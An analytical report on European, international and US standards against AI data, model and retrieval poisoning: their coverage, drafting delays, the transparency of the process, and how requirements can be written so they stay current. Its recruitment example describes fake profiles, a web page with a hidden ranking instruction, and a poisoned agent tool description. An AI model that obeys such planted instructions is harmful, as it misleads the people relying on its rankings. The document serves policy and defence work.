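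The draft defines detection as identifying an attack or an attempted one, which can happen during training, deployment or operation. Control means limiting and containing the consequences over time, including the chance that the attack spreads or happens again. In the recruitment case, the firm could prevent data poisoning by dropping sites that allow anonymous posting, and detect it by noticing that one obscure certificate keeps appearing near the top of the rankings. It might respond by suspending the ranking, and resolve the problem by retraining without the fake profiles. As a form of control, it could have a person review any shortlist before a client acts on it, so that a backdoor it had missed would do less damage.

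Unlike ETSI, CEN-CENELEC defines model poisoning. The definition covers deliberate manipulation of a model's parameters or architecture, the training process, or pre-trained components, and a note lists backdoors among the effects. A separate definition covers model files that run hostile code when loaded. The distinction is useful because a firm that scans its downloads for malicious code has dealt with only the second attack but may believe it has dealt with both.

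The draft also has a clause on "poisoning resistance testing", which EN 304 223 lacks. But the clause takes up less than a page and has no subheadings, while the clause on adversarial testing has four, including one on how much the tester should assume an attacker knows. A poisoning test needs similar assumptions, such as how many fake profiles the attacker can plant and whether the attacker knows the training method. The training method alone made a large difference in the PoisonForge experiments. Two laboratories that made different assumptions could easily test the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

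The stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. If the final text contains such criteria, it will go well beyond EN 304 223. But the introduction lets providers use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify those measures in the technical documentation.

### The page the product looks up

The certificate seller's third option is to edit a web page about the qualification. Under EN 304 223 this isn't data poisoning, because ETSI limits the term to malicious data in training datasets. The firm must still check and sanitise "inputs" as well as data when designing the model, and assess the risks of any permissions the system has on outside data sources. The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks specific to AI, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it.

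The European draft's definition of data poisoning covers retrieval, but its scope repeats the AI Act's narrower wording. CEN-CENELEC also defines indirect prompt injection separately. If the edited page falsely states that a respected university awards the certificate, the attack looks like data poisoning and belongs under the five headings. If the page contains a hidden instruction to rank certificate holders first, the attack looks like indirect prompt injection, and the closest match is probably a clause on threats to generative AI. That clause is about a page long at most and isn't divided into the five headings. The firm would want much the same protection in both cases, namely control over which pages the product trusts.

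OWASP avoids some of this difficulty by starting with where the data is kept. It notes in its guidance that training data normally exists only during development, but treats information retrieved to add to a prompt as an exception that needs protection while the system is running. A firm that followed this advice would include its lookup sources in its security plan without first deciding what to call the attack.

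### Advice without requirements

ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), was published on 14 October 2026. According to its published scope, it aims to provide information about the consequences of attacks on AI systems and describe how to detect and mitigate them. Although it is called a standard, it therefore works more like a handbook. The recruitment firm can use it to choose defences, but it sets no requirements that the firm could pass or fail.

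ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent guide to the standard of the same name, says the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model poisoning and prompt injection. The advice covers the nature of each threat, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. One annex deals with federated learning. The guide criticises the standard for largely ignoring insiders at the organisations that develop and use AI. This gap matters for poisoning because an employee who can edit the training set can poison it directly, without buying a domain or planting anything on the web.

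These texts overlap because they draw on the AI Exchange, an OWASP guide separate from its ranked lists of risks. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that OWASP had contributed the guide's security framework to both ISO/IEC 27090 and the standard for the AI Act. Similar recommendations in the three documents are therefore not three independent opinions. The AI Exchange is free, has more than 300 pages and changes constantly, according to *owasp ai exchange showcase* (van der Veer, 2026). The German edition of the CEN-CENELEC draft costs at least 149.80 euros, while EN 304 223 is free to download.

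NIST's taxonomy of attacks contains no requirements. The recruitment firm could use it to name the attacks in its threat analysis and to see which defences researchers have already broken. NIST also released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. A profile adds considerations and priorities for a particular field to the general outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used voluntary guide to managing security. The draft's three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. A firm that already organises its security around the framework could use the profile to add defences against poisoning to its existing routines, but would have to look elsewhere for detailed guidance on screening a dataset.

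### Coverage compared

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Data poisoning | Model poisoning | Retrieval poisoning | Technique, outcome or paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Published, voluntary | Yes | Indirectly, through supply-chain rules | Indirectly, through rules on inputs and permissions | Mostly paperwork and process; a general outcome ("withstand"); one firm technique (hashes) |
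| prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC) | Draft | Yes, own clause | Yes, own clause | In the definition, but not clearly in the scope | Outcomes, with testing and extensive documentation |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (ISO/IEC) | Published, guidance only | Yes | Yes | Through advice on prompt injection | Describes techniques; requires nothing |
| AI Exchange (OWASP) | Continuously updated, voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Names techniques |
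| *AI Data Security* (US and allied agencies) | Published, voluntary | Yes, in most detail | Only in passing | Partly, as data used in operation | Names techniques, mainly for provenance and integrity |
| NIST taxonomy | Published; next edition in draft | Yes | Yes | Yes, as indirect prompt injection | Vocabulary and a survey of techniques; requires nothing |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft released | Yes | Through the supply chain | Partly | Outcomes, all voluntary |

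The documents that name techniques are all voluntary advice. EN 304 223 firmly requires only one technique, releasing hashes, which protects the recruitment firm from a file that someone altered after publication. Hashes do not protect the firm from fake profiles or from a model that its own publisher poisoned.

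## How long does it take to write and revise a standard?

The main texts on AI poisoning have taken between ten months and more than four years to write. ETSI was the quickest, turning a British government code into a European Standard within 2025. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282, which is meant to support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, is planned for January 2027, more than three and a half years after the Commission's request. NIST's taxonomy took more than four years to go from first draft to first finished edition, even though it sets no requirements and NIST doesn't put it to a vote.

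### Two missed deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The first deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed it. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

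CEN-CENELEC was never going to meet the second deadline for the cybersecurity standard. It began work on the standard only in October 2024, more than 16 months after the request. It planned to submit a draft for public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, by 27 August 2025. Even on that schedule, the draft would have been receiving its first public comments when the Commission wanted the finished standard. CEN-CENELEC opened the enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

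The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date but still lists the draft at the enquiry stage. If the standard is published on that date, drafting will have taken 19 months, and the enquiry and later stages another eight.

The only AI Act standard to complete the process so far is EN 18286, on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its compliance. The European Parliament dates its publication to October 2026, although Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, already listed it as published in July. The two dates may refer to different steps. CEN-CENELEC was about to open the enquiry on that standard in late October 2025, so publication took roughly eight to twelve months from then. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would appear between January and May 2027, which puts the catalogue date at the optimistic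 end.

By then the delay had changed the law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that the Commission proposed a package of simpler digital rules in November 2025. The part on AI, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law on 29 May 2026, nine weeks before most of the AI Act's rules came into force. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as the recruitment firm's product, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate to 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one stated reason. National governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

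So a committee's delay gave every provider of a high-risk system more time, including those with poor defences against poisoning. The alternative was to enforce a "resilience" requirement before anyone had agreed what it meant in practice, which would have left each company to argue its own case.

Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. The European Parliament noted that the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026. Many high-risk products depend on these models.

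### Where the time goes

Suppose a security researcher in France has read the Souly study and wants the European standard to require testers to assume that an attacker can plant a few hundred documents, however large the training set is.

To propose this during drafting, the researcher has to join the working group through the French standards body. CEN and CENELEC don't pay experts for their time, so an employer has to pay for many months of meetings. Replying to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the European Commission listed the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of standardisation skills among the main difficulties for groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. The EU gives these groups grants, which average from 366,000 euros a year for the trade unions to 1.65 million for small businesses, but the money has to cover standards of every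 kind.

Delegates also have many projects to follow. In July 2026 the European AI committee, JTC 21, had 35 standards in development and its international counterpart had 48. Luxembourg's national committee, which follows both, had 28 delegates. Larger countries can send more people, but the same specialists are in demand everywhere, and few of them know both machine learning and how to draft standards.

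Next, the working group has to reach consensus, which in standards work means that no important stakeholder continues to oppose the draft. This does not require unanimity, but it can still take many meetings. A company that trains models might object to any fixed number of documents, and a testing laboratory might answer that its results would be meaningless without one. The group would then have to find wording that both could accept.

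That wording must also be consistent with related drafts. JTC 21 is writing separate standards on risk management and on the quality of datasets, and both are relevant to poisoning. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials and scientists reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they related to one another. A drafting group can't fix such problems in the two months that were left before the first deadline.

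Adopting an existing standard might have saved time, but the European Commission ruled out the obvious candidate for quality management, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It concluded that the standard and the AI Act rest on different ideas of risk and that their management systems serve different purposes. The Commission had also based its 2023 request for standards on the proposed regulation, which was still changing, and it replaced that request almost a year after the final Act appeared.

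Once the working group has a draft, the national bodies of 34 countries hold a public enquiry. They circulate the text, which is available in English, French and German, and collect comments. Researchers who never joined the working group can comment too. Under the normal procedure, the drafters then revise the text in response to the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the result. Every member must then adopt the standard nationally without changing it.

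A published standard carries no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. The Commission first compares the standard with the Act and the original request, using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible. It could be hard for the short clause on poisoning tests in prEN 18282 to meet the second condition. If the Commission is not satisfied, the standard needs more work, or the Commission can reconsider writing its own technical rules, called "common specifications". The European Parliament or a member state can object even after the reference is published.

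The Commission tries to avoid a rejection at this late stage by sending observers to JTC 21. When it replied, it had seven observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. It described the other two, one of whom came from the cybersecurity unit, as less actively involved.

### The quicker routes

ETSI's experience suggests that national votes are not the main cause of delay. The British government published its code of practice in January 2025. ETSI issued a technical specification based on it in April and adopted the European Standard on 8 December, after a vote by national standards organisations. The whole process took less than two months longer than the delay between the planned and actual opening of CEN-CENELEC's enquiry on prEN 18282.

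This comparison slightly overstates ETSI's speed. According to techUK, its committee started from a text that had already been through a wide consultation in 2024, so much of the debate took place before the committee began work. ETSI was also writing voluntary requirements that didn't have to match the articles of a law. It could leave questions open, as it did with the duty to "withstand" poisoning, but CEN-CENELEC has to settle them if assessors are to rely on the answers. ETSI hadn't finished by early 2026 either, as a companion specification on conformity assessment was still in development.

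NIST's documents don't need national votes or a legal check. It released its first draft taxonomy, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues' *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), on 30 October 2019 and allowed three months for comments. Staff were still reviewing those comments in December 2020, more than a year after the release, according to *Artificial Intelligence Adversarial Machine Learning*, an archived page from NCCoE, a NIST cybersecurity centre.

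That draft never became a final document. On 8 March 2023, NIST replaced it with Oprea and Vassilev's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), whose keywords included backdoor attacks and chatbots, both absent from the 2019 keywords. This time NIST deliberately kept comments open for almost seven months and asked readers to send the latest attacks. It published the finished edition on 4 January 2024, three months after comments closed. The earlier delay therefore had less to do with procedure than with whether a few people had time to finish the work.

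The second edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), appeared in March 2025, 14 months after the first. It restructured the material on generative AI and added an index of attacks and defences. NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year from then on, according to the announcement reproduced in Narayanan's *NIST Report* (2025). But it didn't release the next draft until 9 November 2026, almost 20 months later. Comments are still open, so the third edition is unlikely to appear before 2027. Even a small team with few constraints and a plan to update annually has taken closer to two years.

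### How far behind the attacks?

The table measures the time from four attack findings to the texts that came after them.

| Attack finding | Date | NIST taxonomy | ETSI baseline requirements | prEN 18282, if published in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backdoor in an image classifier | 2017 | About 2 years to the first draft (October 2019); over 6 years to the first edition (January 2024) | Over 7 years to the specification (April 2025) | Over 9 years |
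| A near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough | October 2025 | 13 months to the draft of November 2026 | 2 months to the full standard (December 2025) | 15 months |
| Ten poisoned examples among a thousand | May 2026 | 6 months to the same draft | Standard came 5 months before the finding | 8 months |
| False facts saved in an agent's memory | August 2026 | 3 months to the same draft | Standard came 8 months before the finding | 5 months |

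These are minimum lags, because a text published after a finding may not take account of it. The two-month lag in the ETSI column is the clearest example. By October 2025 the requirements had been public as a specification for half a year, and it was probably too late for a new experiment to change them. The last two rows of the European column have the same limitation. CEN-CENELEC's draft went out for enquiry in the month PoisonForge appeared and three months before Forcepoint described its attack on agents' memories, so either could have been added only through a comment on the draft.

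The long lags in the first row arose instead because no committee had started drafting for most of those nine years, since few companies were building products on models that strangers could poison. Once a body started, it usually took one to three years to write a standard and somewhat less to revise one. Attack research moves faster than that, as three of the four findings appeared within a single year.

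How much a lag matters depends on what the new finding changes. NIST's 2019 draft already covered poisoning in general, and a company that vetted its data as a result would have had some protection against attacks that nobody had yet described. The lag mattered more for the Souly result, because a company following older advice could have wrongly concluded that a bigger training set was safer.

### The shortcut of October 2025

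After the second missed deadline, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted an emergency package. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then pass them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it. Any comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version, which JTC 21 would start preparing immediately after publication. The aim was to have the standards available by the end of 2026, but the current catalogue date for prEN 18282 is just after that.

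The package cuts time from the stages where outsiders have the most say. Working groups that might have spent months arguing over a draft get a nearly finished text from a handful of colleagues. National bodies lose their second vote. The French researcher could submit a sound comment about poisoned documents, and the standard could still be published without addressing it, even if everyone agreed with the comment.

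If CEN-CENELEC skips the vote on prEN 18282 and postpones the comments, the standard's technical content on poisoning will date from the May 2026 draft. That content will be almost 19 months old when the recruitment firm's legal duties begin in December 2027, and nearly 27 months old when the rules first apply to AI built into regulated products.

CEN and CENELEC call the package "an exceptional and temporary measure". They defend it by pointing out that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation. They also describe consensus and inclusiveness as principles they have to balance against speed. There are good arguments for the ordinary, slower procedure. Engineers from companies that build these systems can say which defences are workable, and consumer groups and unions can say who gets hurt when a defence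 fails. A standard that one faction pushed through would also be easier to challenge in the Official Journal process or in court.

Publishing first and revising soon afterwards could be the better approach when a subject changes this quickly, since a slightly outdated standard is more useful to an assessor than no standard. But this depends on the second version arriving. CEN and CENELEC have promised to start on it but have given no date for finishing, and such plans tend to slip, as NIST's plan for annual updates did.

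### Who gets to see the drafts

Doubts about the legitimacy of this process are older than the delays. Two months before the Commission made its request, Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights. Legitimacy matters because the private organisations that write harmonised standards are producing something close to legislation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016, in a case about building materials, that these standards form part of EU law, and in March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them.

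In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies" and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

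The rules keep standards work closed to outsiders. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the organisations that take part, and under their code of conduct, participants are not to reveal who said what, or whom that person works for, without consent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it doesn't itself hold the experts' affiliations. For each expert, JTC 21's online platform lists only the national body that appointed them.

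In response to the charge of domination, the Commission cited a 2025 survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it looks because outsiders can't access the platform that holds the results, and an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients, which is what the complainant wanted to know. The number of experts from each group is also weak evidence of who writes the text.

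The Commission argued more persuasively against applying its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the standards need. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

Anjinho, the Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied and sent staff to ask whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness. The decision came on 25 November 2026, 14 months after the inquiry opened. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission properly reviews the standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions.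 Two days later, the Ombudsman publicised the request under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The decision does not bind the standards bodies, which are private organisations.

Anjinho had warned in April, about EU policymaking in general, that "speed cannot come at the expense of legitimacy", as quoted in Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). In AI standard-setting, speed and legitimacy conflict less than this suggests. Skipping a vote or postponing comments does save time at the expense of legitimacy, but secrecy doesn't save much time, and in the case of poisoning it may waste some. The people who discover new attacks are mostly academics and security researchers outside JTC 21, who can't see a draft until the enquiry, when changing it is slowest.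 Earlier publication would bring in more comments to answer, but some would arrive while the drafters could still use them. Listing each expert's employer would add no drafting time.

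## Can a standard be written so that it does not go out of date?

If a committee needs two years to change a standard, it can try to write one that rarely needs changing, usually by using flexible wording that leaves the choice of technique to the company. The HIPAA Security Rule, which sets US requirements for protecting electronic health records, has been virtually unchanged for more than 20 years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HIPAA Security Rule Proposed Changes in 2025* (2025). Attacks on health organisations increased greatly in that time, and in January 2025 the US government, which no longer thought the flexible wording was enough, proposed replacing much of it with firm requirements.

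Besides requirements that specify a result, drafters use references to the "state of the art", replaceable annexes, dated editions, and maintained catalogues of attacks. Most standards combine these methods.

### One requirement written two ways

Suppose that a committee published a standard in December 2025, the month ETSI adopted EN 304 223, and that the recruitment firm with the applicant-ranking product has to follow it. A prescriptive requirement, which names the technique, might read:

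*Before each training run, the developer shall compare every downloaded dataset and model file with the hash its publisher released, and shall reject any file that does not match.*

An outcome requirement, which names the result, might read:

*The developer shall ensure that an outsider who plants false or hostile material in anything the system learns from or consults cannot move an applicant more than five places on a shortlist, and shall test this before each release.*

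An engineer could meet the prescriptive version with a short script, and an assessor could check it by reading a log. The outcome version takes much more work, because the firm has to create fake profiles, train a copy of the model on them and measure how much the rankings change.

In February 2026 MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gained an entry called "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", according to an unofficial summary also titled *MITRE ATLAS*. Suppose that by then the firm's product is an agent that uses a free tool to check whether qualifications are genuine. Suppose also that the certificate seller wrote the tool and used its description to instruct the agent to treat the seller's certificates as equal to a degree.

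| Attack | Prescriptive version | Outcome version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the open model after its publisher released it | Stops it, because the hashes differ | Covers it, if the firm's tests reveal the effect |
| The seller plants fake profiles on sites the firm scrapes | Misses it, because nobody published a hash for those pages | Covers it, and the firm can test for it with fake profiles of its own |
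| The seller publishes a poisoned tool | Misses it, because the tool is not a dataset or model file | Covers it, but a test from before February 2026 probably left it out |

Under the prescriptive version, the firm passes its audit while the seller's customers rise to the top of the list. The outcome version makes the firm responsible for the tool, because the agent consults the tool's description. But the firm could have passed an honest test in January, using planted profiles and edited web pages, and it has no duty to test again until it releases a new version. The outcome version therefore also needs to require a new test when the attacks change, even if the product doesn't. The draft European standard, prEN 18282, has a clause on "life cycle triggers" for testing, which would be a natural place for this rule.

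Outcome requirements can also go out of date, usually through their definitions. The outcome version covers the tool only because its wording is broad, "anything the system learns from or consults". If it had used ETSI's narrower definition of data poisoning, it would have missed the tool, as the hash check did.

The limit of five places is another weakness. It makes sense for a shortlist, but the same standard might also have to cover loan decisions and medical devices. The committee would probably leave each firm to choose its own measure and limit, and firms would tend to choose limits they could meet.

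### A choice between the two

The payment card industry offers both kinds of requirement in its Data Security Standard, PCI DSS, which applies to businesses that handle card details. Version 4.0 came out on 31 March 2022, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change*. It kept the detailed requirements, now called the "defined approach", and added a "customized approach", which lets a business meet a requirement's stated objective in its own way. *PCI DSS v4.0*, from PCI SSC, the council that writes the standard, explains that businesses had asked for this because new technologies often didn't fit the traditional approach.

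A business that takes the customised route has to do some of the standard-writer's work itself. According to *PCI DSS v4.0* (Goodspeed, 2022), it must describe its control, test it, explain how it will monitor it over time, and write a risk analysis showing that the control protects at least as well as the detailed requirement would. An assessor, who must not have helped design the control, then devises and runs tests specific to it.

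PCI SSC recommends the customised approach only for "risk-mature" organisations, which have trained staff and an established way of managing risk. A business that needs an assessor's help to design a control may not be a good candidate. Businesses that assess themselves can't use the approach, according to the copy of the rules on WithPCI, an unofficial site. In June 2026, four years after introducing the option, PCI SSC published further guidance on it and a related option, describing both as "often misunderstood". It warned that an assessor may be unable to validate a control if the paperwork is incomplete.

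This arrangement would be hard to copy for poisoning, because "at least as well" requires a baseline for comparison. Card security has detailed requirements that businesses and assessors have used for years. The only technique that EN 304 223 firmly requires is releasing hashes, which does not protect against fake profiles, so a firm that took no measures against them would be equally well protected.

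### When a technique is out of reach

prEN 18282 has a shorter provision for firms that can't use a particular technique. Principle 3, in the introduction, starts from the observation that AI security techniques are still evolving and that some are not mature or available for every kind of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", CEN-CENELEC lets the provider apply alternative measures that it can justify in its technical documentation.

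If the publisher of the recruitment firm's open model never disclosed its training data, the firm can't trace where that data came from. Under Principle 3, it could test the model more thoroughly, have a person review every shortlist, and record its reasons. Without a provision like this, the firm would have to give up the model or produce meaningless paperwork.

The PCI SSC article *PCI DSS v4.0* explains that a business uses "compensating controls" when a genuine constraint stops it from meeting a requirement, and the customised approach when it prefers another method. Principle 3 covers only the first situation. It helps when a defence isn't available yet, but offers no clear way to drop an available defence that attackers have learned to beat. A provider might have to keep paying for the old technique while adding a better one.

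Principle 3 is also looser than either PCI option in that it doesn't itself require the alternative to protect equally well. The HIPAA Security Rule, which covers US health organisations, applies a stricter version of the same idea. It labels some specifications "addressable", and an organisation that finds one of these unreasonable for its circumstances must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative that is reasonable. The regulator, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), is concerned that some organisations misread "addressable" as optional, according to Covington's *HHS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Update the HIPAA Security Rule* (2025). HHS has proposed making every specification mandatory, with limited exceptions. Its concern doesn't show how common the misreading was, but it suggests a risk that Principle 3, which asks for less, will also be treated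 as optional.

### Pointing to the state of the art

Principle 4 of the European draft aims for protection "in line with the state of the art", so the duty rises as defences improve, without a revision to the standard. The HIPAA proposal similarly requires encryption that follows "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations".

The proposal doesn't name the standards or the sources. The EHR Association, which represents makers of health record software, lists this among its concerns in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026). A firm could follow one respected source and learn after a breach that the regulator meant another. The government still has time to fix the wording because it has moved the target date for the final rule to July 2027, according to the EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026).

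Specialists agree enough about encryption to fill the gap fairly easily, but they have no comparable agreement on defences against poisoning. "State of the art" can mean common practice, the best product on sale or the best published result, and these may be years apart. The recruitment firm could argue that it means a duplicate filter, because its competitors use one, while a researcher could argue that it means a certified defence, because somebody has demonstrated one on a small model.

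### Annexes, supplements and editions

Another method is to put lasting duties in the main clauses and anything likely to change in an annex. prEN 18282 partly does this. Its clauses require providers to identify threats and choose measures, while Annex A gives examples of both. Annex A is "informative", so it sets no requirements, and the duties still apply if the examples become dated. But Annex D, on AI-specific assets, is "normative", or binding. If a binding list of assets left out tool descriptions, a provider could omit them from its analysis and still claim to conform.

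An annex helps keep a standard up to date only if the committee can replace it faster than the rest of the standard. This is difficult for a harmonised standard, because the presumption of conformity depends on the Commission having checked the text. If a few experts could rewrite a binding annex every month, they could change what satisfies the law without review.

The payment card council publishes its newer advice separately from the standard, in "information supplements". *Just Published* (Malone, 2026) announced one on AI security on 15 September 2026. Supplements give guidance and don't add requirements, so the council can publish them without a new edition of the standard, but businesses are free to ignore them.

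The main text of PCI DSS changes through numbered editions, so a contract can name one, and an assessor and a business can be sure they are reading the same words. In June 2026 the council asked for comments on the current edition, version 4.0.1, as listed in Malone's *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2026). The drawback is that a certificate does not show whether a firm is protected against attacks that appeared after the edition. If the next edition is late, as several of the AI texts have been, firms can keep earning certificates against an old list of threats.

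### Catalogues that change every month

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attack techniques, real cases and countermeasures. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases and introduced "rapid response" reports on major incidents. Banks, security vendors and technology companies contribute to the knowledge base.

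ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to about 101 by May 2026 (CyberDefenders, *MITRE ATLAS*). The October list included poisoning of an agent's memory, ten months before Forcepoint published its version of that attack. None of the standards bodies has moved nearly this fast.

Such a catalogue is hard to turn into a requirement. A firm can't promise to defend against a list that will change next month, and an assessor can't check last year's work against this month's list. CyberDefenders advises citing a particular release, which solves the problem by turning the catalogue back into a dated edition.

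Catalogues also encourage firms to count the entries they have dealt with. Security teams often colour in a chart of attack techniques to show which ones they can detect, but a coloured box may stand for a strong defence or a weak one. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense now offers a way to measure how deep and effective coverage is, summarised in its *Blog Posts*, but for an older MITRE catalogue of conventional attacks.

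The OWASP (2026) list for applications built on language models, whose third version appeared in August, is shorter and easier to use. It ranks ten risks, with data and model poisoning fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) says that for this edition it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that prompt injection came first but would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. This is plausible, but it means a reader can't tell from the ranking how often an attack succeeds. A list of ten can also drop a risk that hasn't shrunk, because others have grown.

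A catalogue may be more useful for deciding when to test than for deciding what to require. ATLAS grades each technique as "feasible" if researchers have shown it in an academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The outcome requirement for the recruitment firm could also require it to test again within 90 days whenever ATLAS lists a relevant poisoning technique as demonstrated or realized. The tests would then change without any change to the requirement's wording. The European Commission might object that this lets a private US organisation decide what European companies have to test.

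### A theorem about fixed rules

Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist who co-wrote the agency's taxonomy of attacks, argues that no fixed set of defences can be enough. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and the following month NIST presented it as support for replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating.

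The argument concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that determine which prompts an AI system accepts. Its assumptions are that everything the system does is computation, that the guardrails are finite, and that prompts can be of any length. The set of forbidden prompts must then be infinite, because a finite set would have a longest prompt, and an attacker could make a longer forbidden one by adding a harmless sentence about the weather and telling the system to ignore it.

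Vassilev then imagines a checker, C(T, p), that returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. According to the theorem, for any such checker there is a true statement T for which C(T, p) ≠ 1, whatever the proof p.

The proof uses the statement "every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt and *n* is a large number. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Now suppose a program searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some prompt, and then prints that prompt. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to store (about 20 bits for *n* = 1,000,000). When *n* is large enough, the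 program is therefore far shorter than *n* bits. If it ever printed a prompt, it would contradict the statement the checker had just confirmed for that prompt. So the checker can never confirm the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will get past any fixed policy goes further than the proof. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without confirming it. A guardrail that blocked everything would stop every attack, although it would also make the system useless. The conclusion therefore also needs the condition that the guardrail must let legitimate requests through, which the proof doesn't include.

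Real systems also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case, but a more persuasive argument is the practical one that there are far too many possible prompts to test them all.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a related limit that does include the condition. Here, a gatekeeper reads AI-written programs and decides which may run. No finite rulebook with machine-checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Watching a program will eventually reveal any forbidden action it takes, but can't prove that it will never take one. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem comes from specially constructed programs rather than typical ones. The theorem describes the worst case and gives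 no probability of harm.

Neither theorem is about poisoning. Vassilev mentions cleaning training data as a kind of guardrail, but analyses only attacks that arrive through the prompt. Retrieval poisoning comes closest, because the planted text reaches the model along with the user's question. Data poisoning differs because the attacker has to act first. A certified defence's guarantee doesn't contradict the theorem, because it covers a limited attack rather than every possible one.

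A standard can stay the same while the defences it requires change, so the theorem also doesn't rule out a lasting standard. "Search for new attacks every month and update your defences" is a fixed rule. Vassilev's practical advice, as NIST reports it, has much the same form. Organisations should have specialists look for new attacks, update their guardrails against any they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

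That is a sensible goal, but the proof includes no figures for either side's costs. A developer may be able to update a prompt filter in a day, whereas removing a backdoor can mean retraining the model, so monthly updates could be affordable for filters but ruinously expensive for backdoor removal. The proof also doesn't establish how much protection a firm needs. A system that fails on one hostile prompt in ten and a system that fails on one in a trillion are both imperfect, but most buyers would accept the second.

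### The case for precise rules

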